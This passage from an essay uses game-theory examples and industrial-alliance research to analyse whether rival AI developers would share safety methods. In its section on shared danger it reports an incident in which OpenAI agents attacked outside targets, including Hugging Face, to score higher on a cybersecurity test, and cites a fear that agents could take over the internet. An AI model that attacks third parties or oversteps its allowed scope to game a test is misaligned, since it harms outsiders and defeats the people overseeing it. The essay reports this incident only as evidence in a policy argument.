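Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of six developers has a safety method to share. A developer that shares its method loses 3 in advantage, and each of the six, including the sharer, gains 1 in safety. If all six share, each gains 6 and loses 3, for a net gain of 3. A developer that withholds its method while the others share gains 5 and loses nothing. Each developer does better by withholding, whatever the others do, but if all six withhold, none of them gains anything.

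A larger group also makes withholding harder to notice. A developer with only one partner knows whom to blame if it receives nothing, but in a group of six, a member can withhold its work unnoticed for some time while others share theirs. Each member that does contribute reveals its methods to five rivals at once.

More partners can help in other ways, since the rest can continue if one developer leaves. Communication also helped in Agarwal and colleagues' five-firm game, but players could see when somebody had taken from the common pool. Developers would need something similar, such as a record of what each member has contributed. Without one, a larger group will probably share less of what is commercially valuable, though it may still work well for warnings about attacks.

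### Researchers who change employers

Many researchers at rival developers know each other, and some used to be colleagues. Friendship seems more reliable at helping partners learn than at protecting their know-how, so these ties should make joint work more productive but not necessarily safer for the company that knows more.

People change employers, so some knowledge will reach a rival even without an alliance, and the alliance itself causes less of the loss. If B would have lost 4 of the 20 in the example through departing employees anyway, joining would cause only the other 16, and B would need a *c* of 6 instead of 10.

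The same movement of staff also weakens promises of secrecy, as Nypro feared. Even if an AI developer keeps its safety team strictly apart from its product engineers, it may be unable to stop a team member from later joining another competitor.

Researchers at rival companies also share some worries about where AI is going. Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Pachocki, Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

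Such people may want their employers to share more, and Hamel's work suggests that what engineers want matters a good deal from day to day. But signing a statement is a much smaller concession than sharing a training method, and The Decoder noted that the signatories didn't agree with one another. The statement is better evidence of common concern than of willingness to give up an advantage.

### Shared danger against commercial stakes

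If an accident at one company could hurt all of them, common benefits might be large enough to outweigh everything else. Amodei argued along these lines after an incident in July 2026, when a group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet. Amodei wanted every frontier developer to act as if the July incident had happened to it.

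Some people at OpenAI also took the danger seriously. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman described it as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, compared the coming acceleration of AI to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and called for coordination to slow it down.

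Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the idea a more formal basis, though they write mainly about states. They start with a view they reject, that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each side therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this leaves out how much racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose the added risk lowers each side's payoff by 2 whenever either side races, a figure chosen here for illustration. A side that races alone gets 2, less than the 3 it would get if neither raced. But if the other side is certain to race, racing is still better, because it brings 0 instead of −2. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be warranted in that case but think such certainty is implausible.

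Others think money will matter more. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few companies in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Felstead expects competition to distort how developers weigh the costs and benefits of safety, even if they don't intend it. Amodei also accepts that commercial competition can drive a race to the bottom.

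The two sides are partly talking about different quantities. A danger can be enormous while *c* is small, because *c* is only what the joint work adds to a developer's safety. Suppose a developer would lose 10,000 in a catastrophe, and a joint project would reduce the probability of that catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The project would be worth 10 to the developer, which is just enough for B to join in the first version of the example. If the project reduced the probability by half as much, B would refuse, no matter how much its managers feared the catastrophe.

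A company also won't suffer all the harm from a catastrophe. Most of it could fall on people who have no say in what the company shares, so the public might want much more joint work than the developers do.

The commercial view fits the developers' behaviour on training methods better so far, but the shared danger better explains why they work together at all. A serious accident could change this by convincing managers that rivals' safety matters more than they had thought, though they would also need a joint project that was likely to help.

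### Which safeguards carry over?

Several of the safeguards that firms use in industrial alliances would also suit AI developers:

- A firewall around a named safety team can limit what the stronger learner absorbs, if its partner has some way to check that the firewall works.
- Each developer can run its partner's tests on its own computers and return only the results, so that neither has to reveal how it trains its models.
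- The partners can exchange code and data in stages, each waiting for a contribution of similar value before it gives more.
- A gatekeeper, such as the Frontier Model Forum, can record what each member has given and received.
- Outside evaluators with access like an employee's, whom Amodei wants every frontier developer to accept, could check a partner's promises without passing its secrets to a rival.
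- A commitment to test every new model would give each developer a reason to keep its partner's goodwill, since Zeng (2003), in *Managing the cooperative dilemma of joint ventures*, found more cooperation where partners continued to rely on each other's future contributions.

Widening the alliance to cover more markets is unlikely to help, because the developers already compete in most of them.
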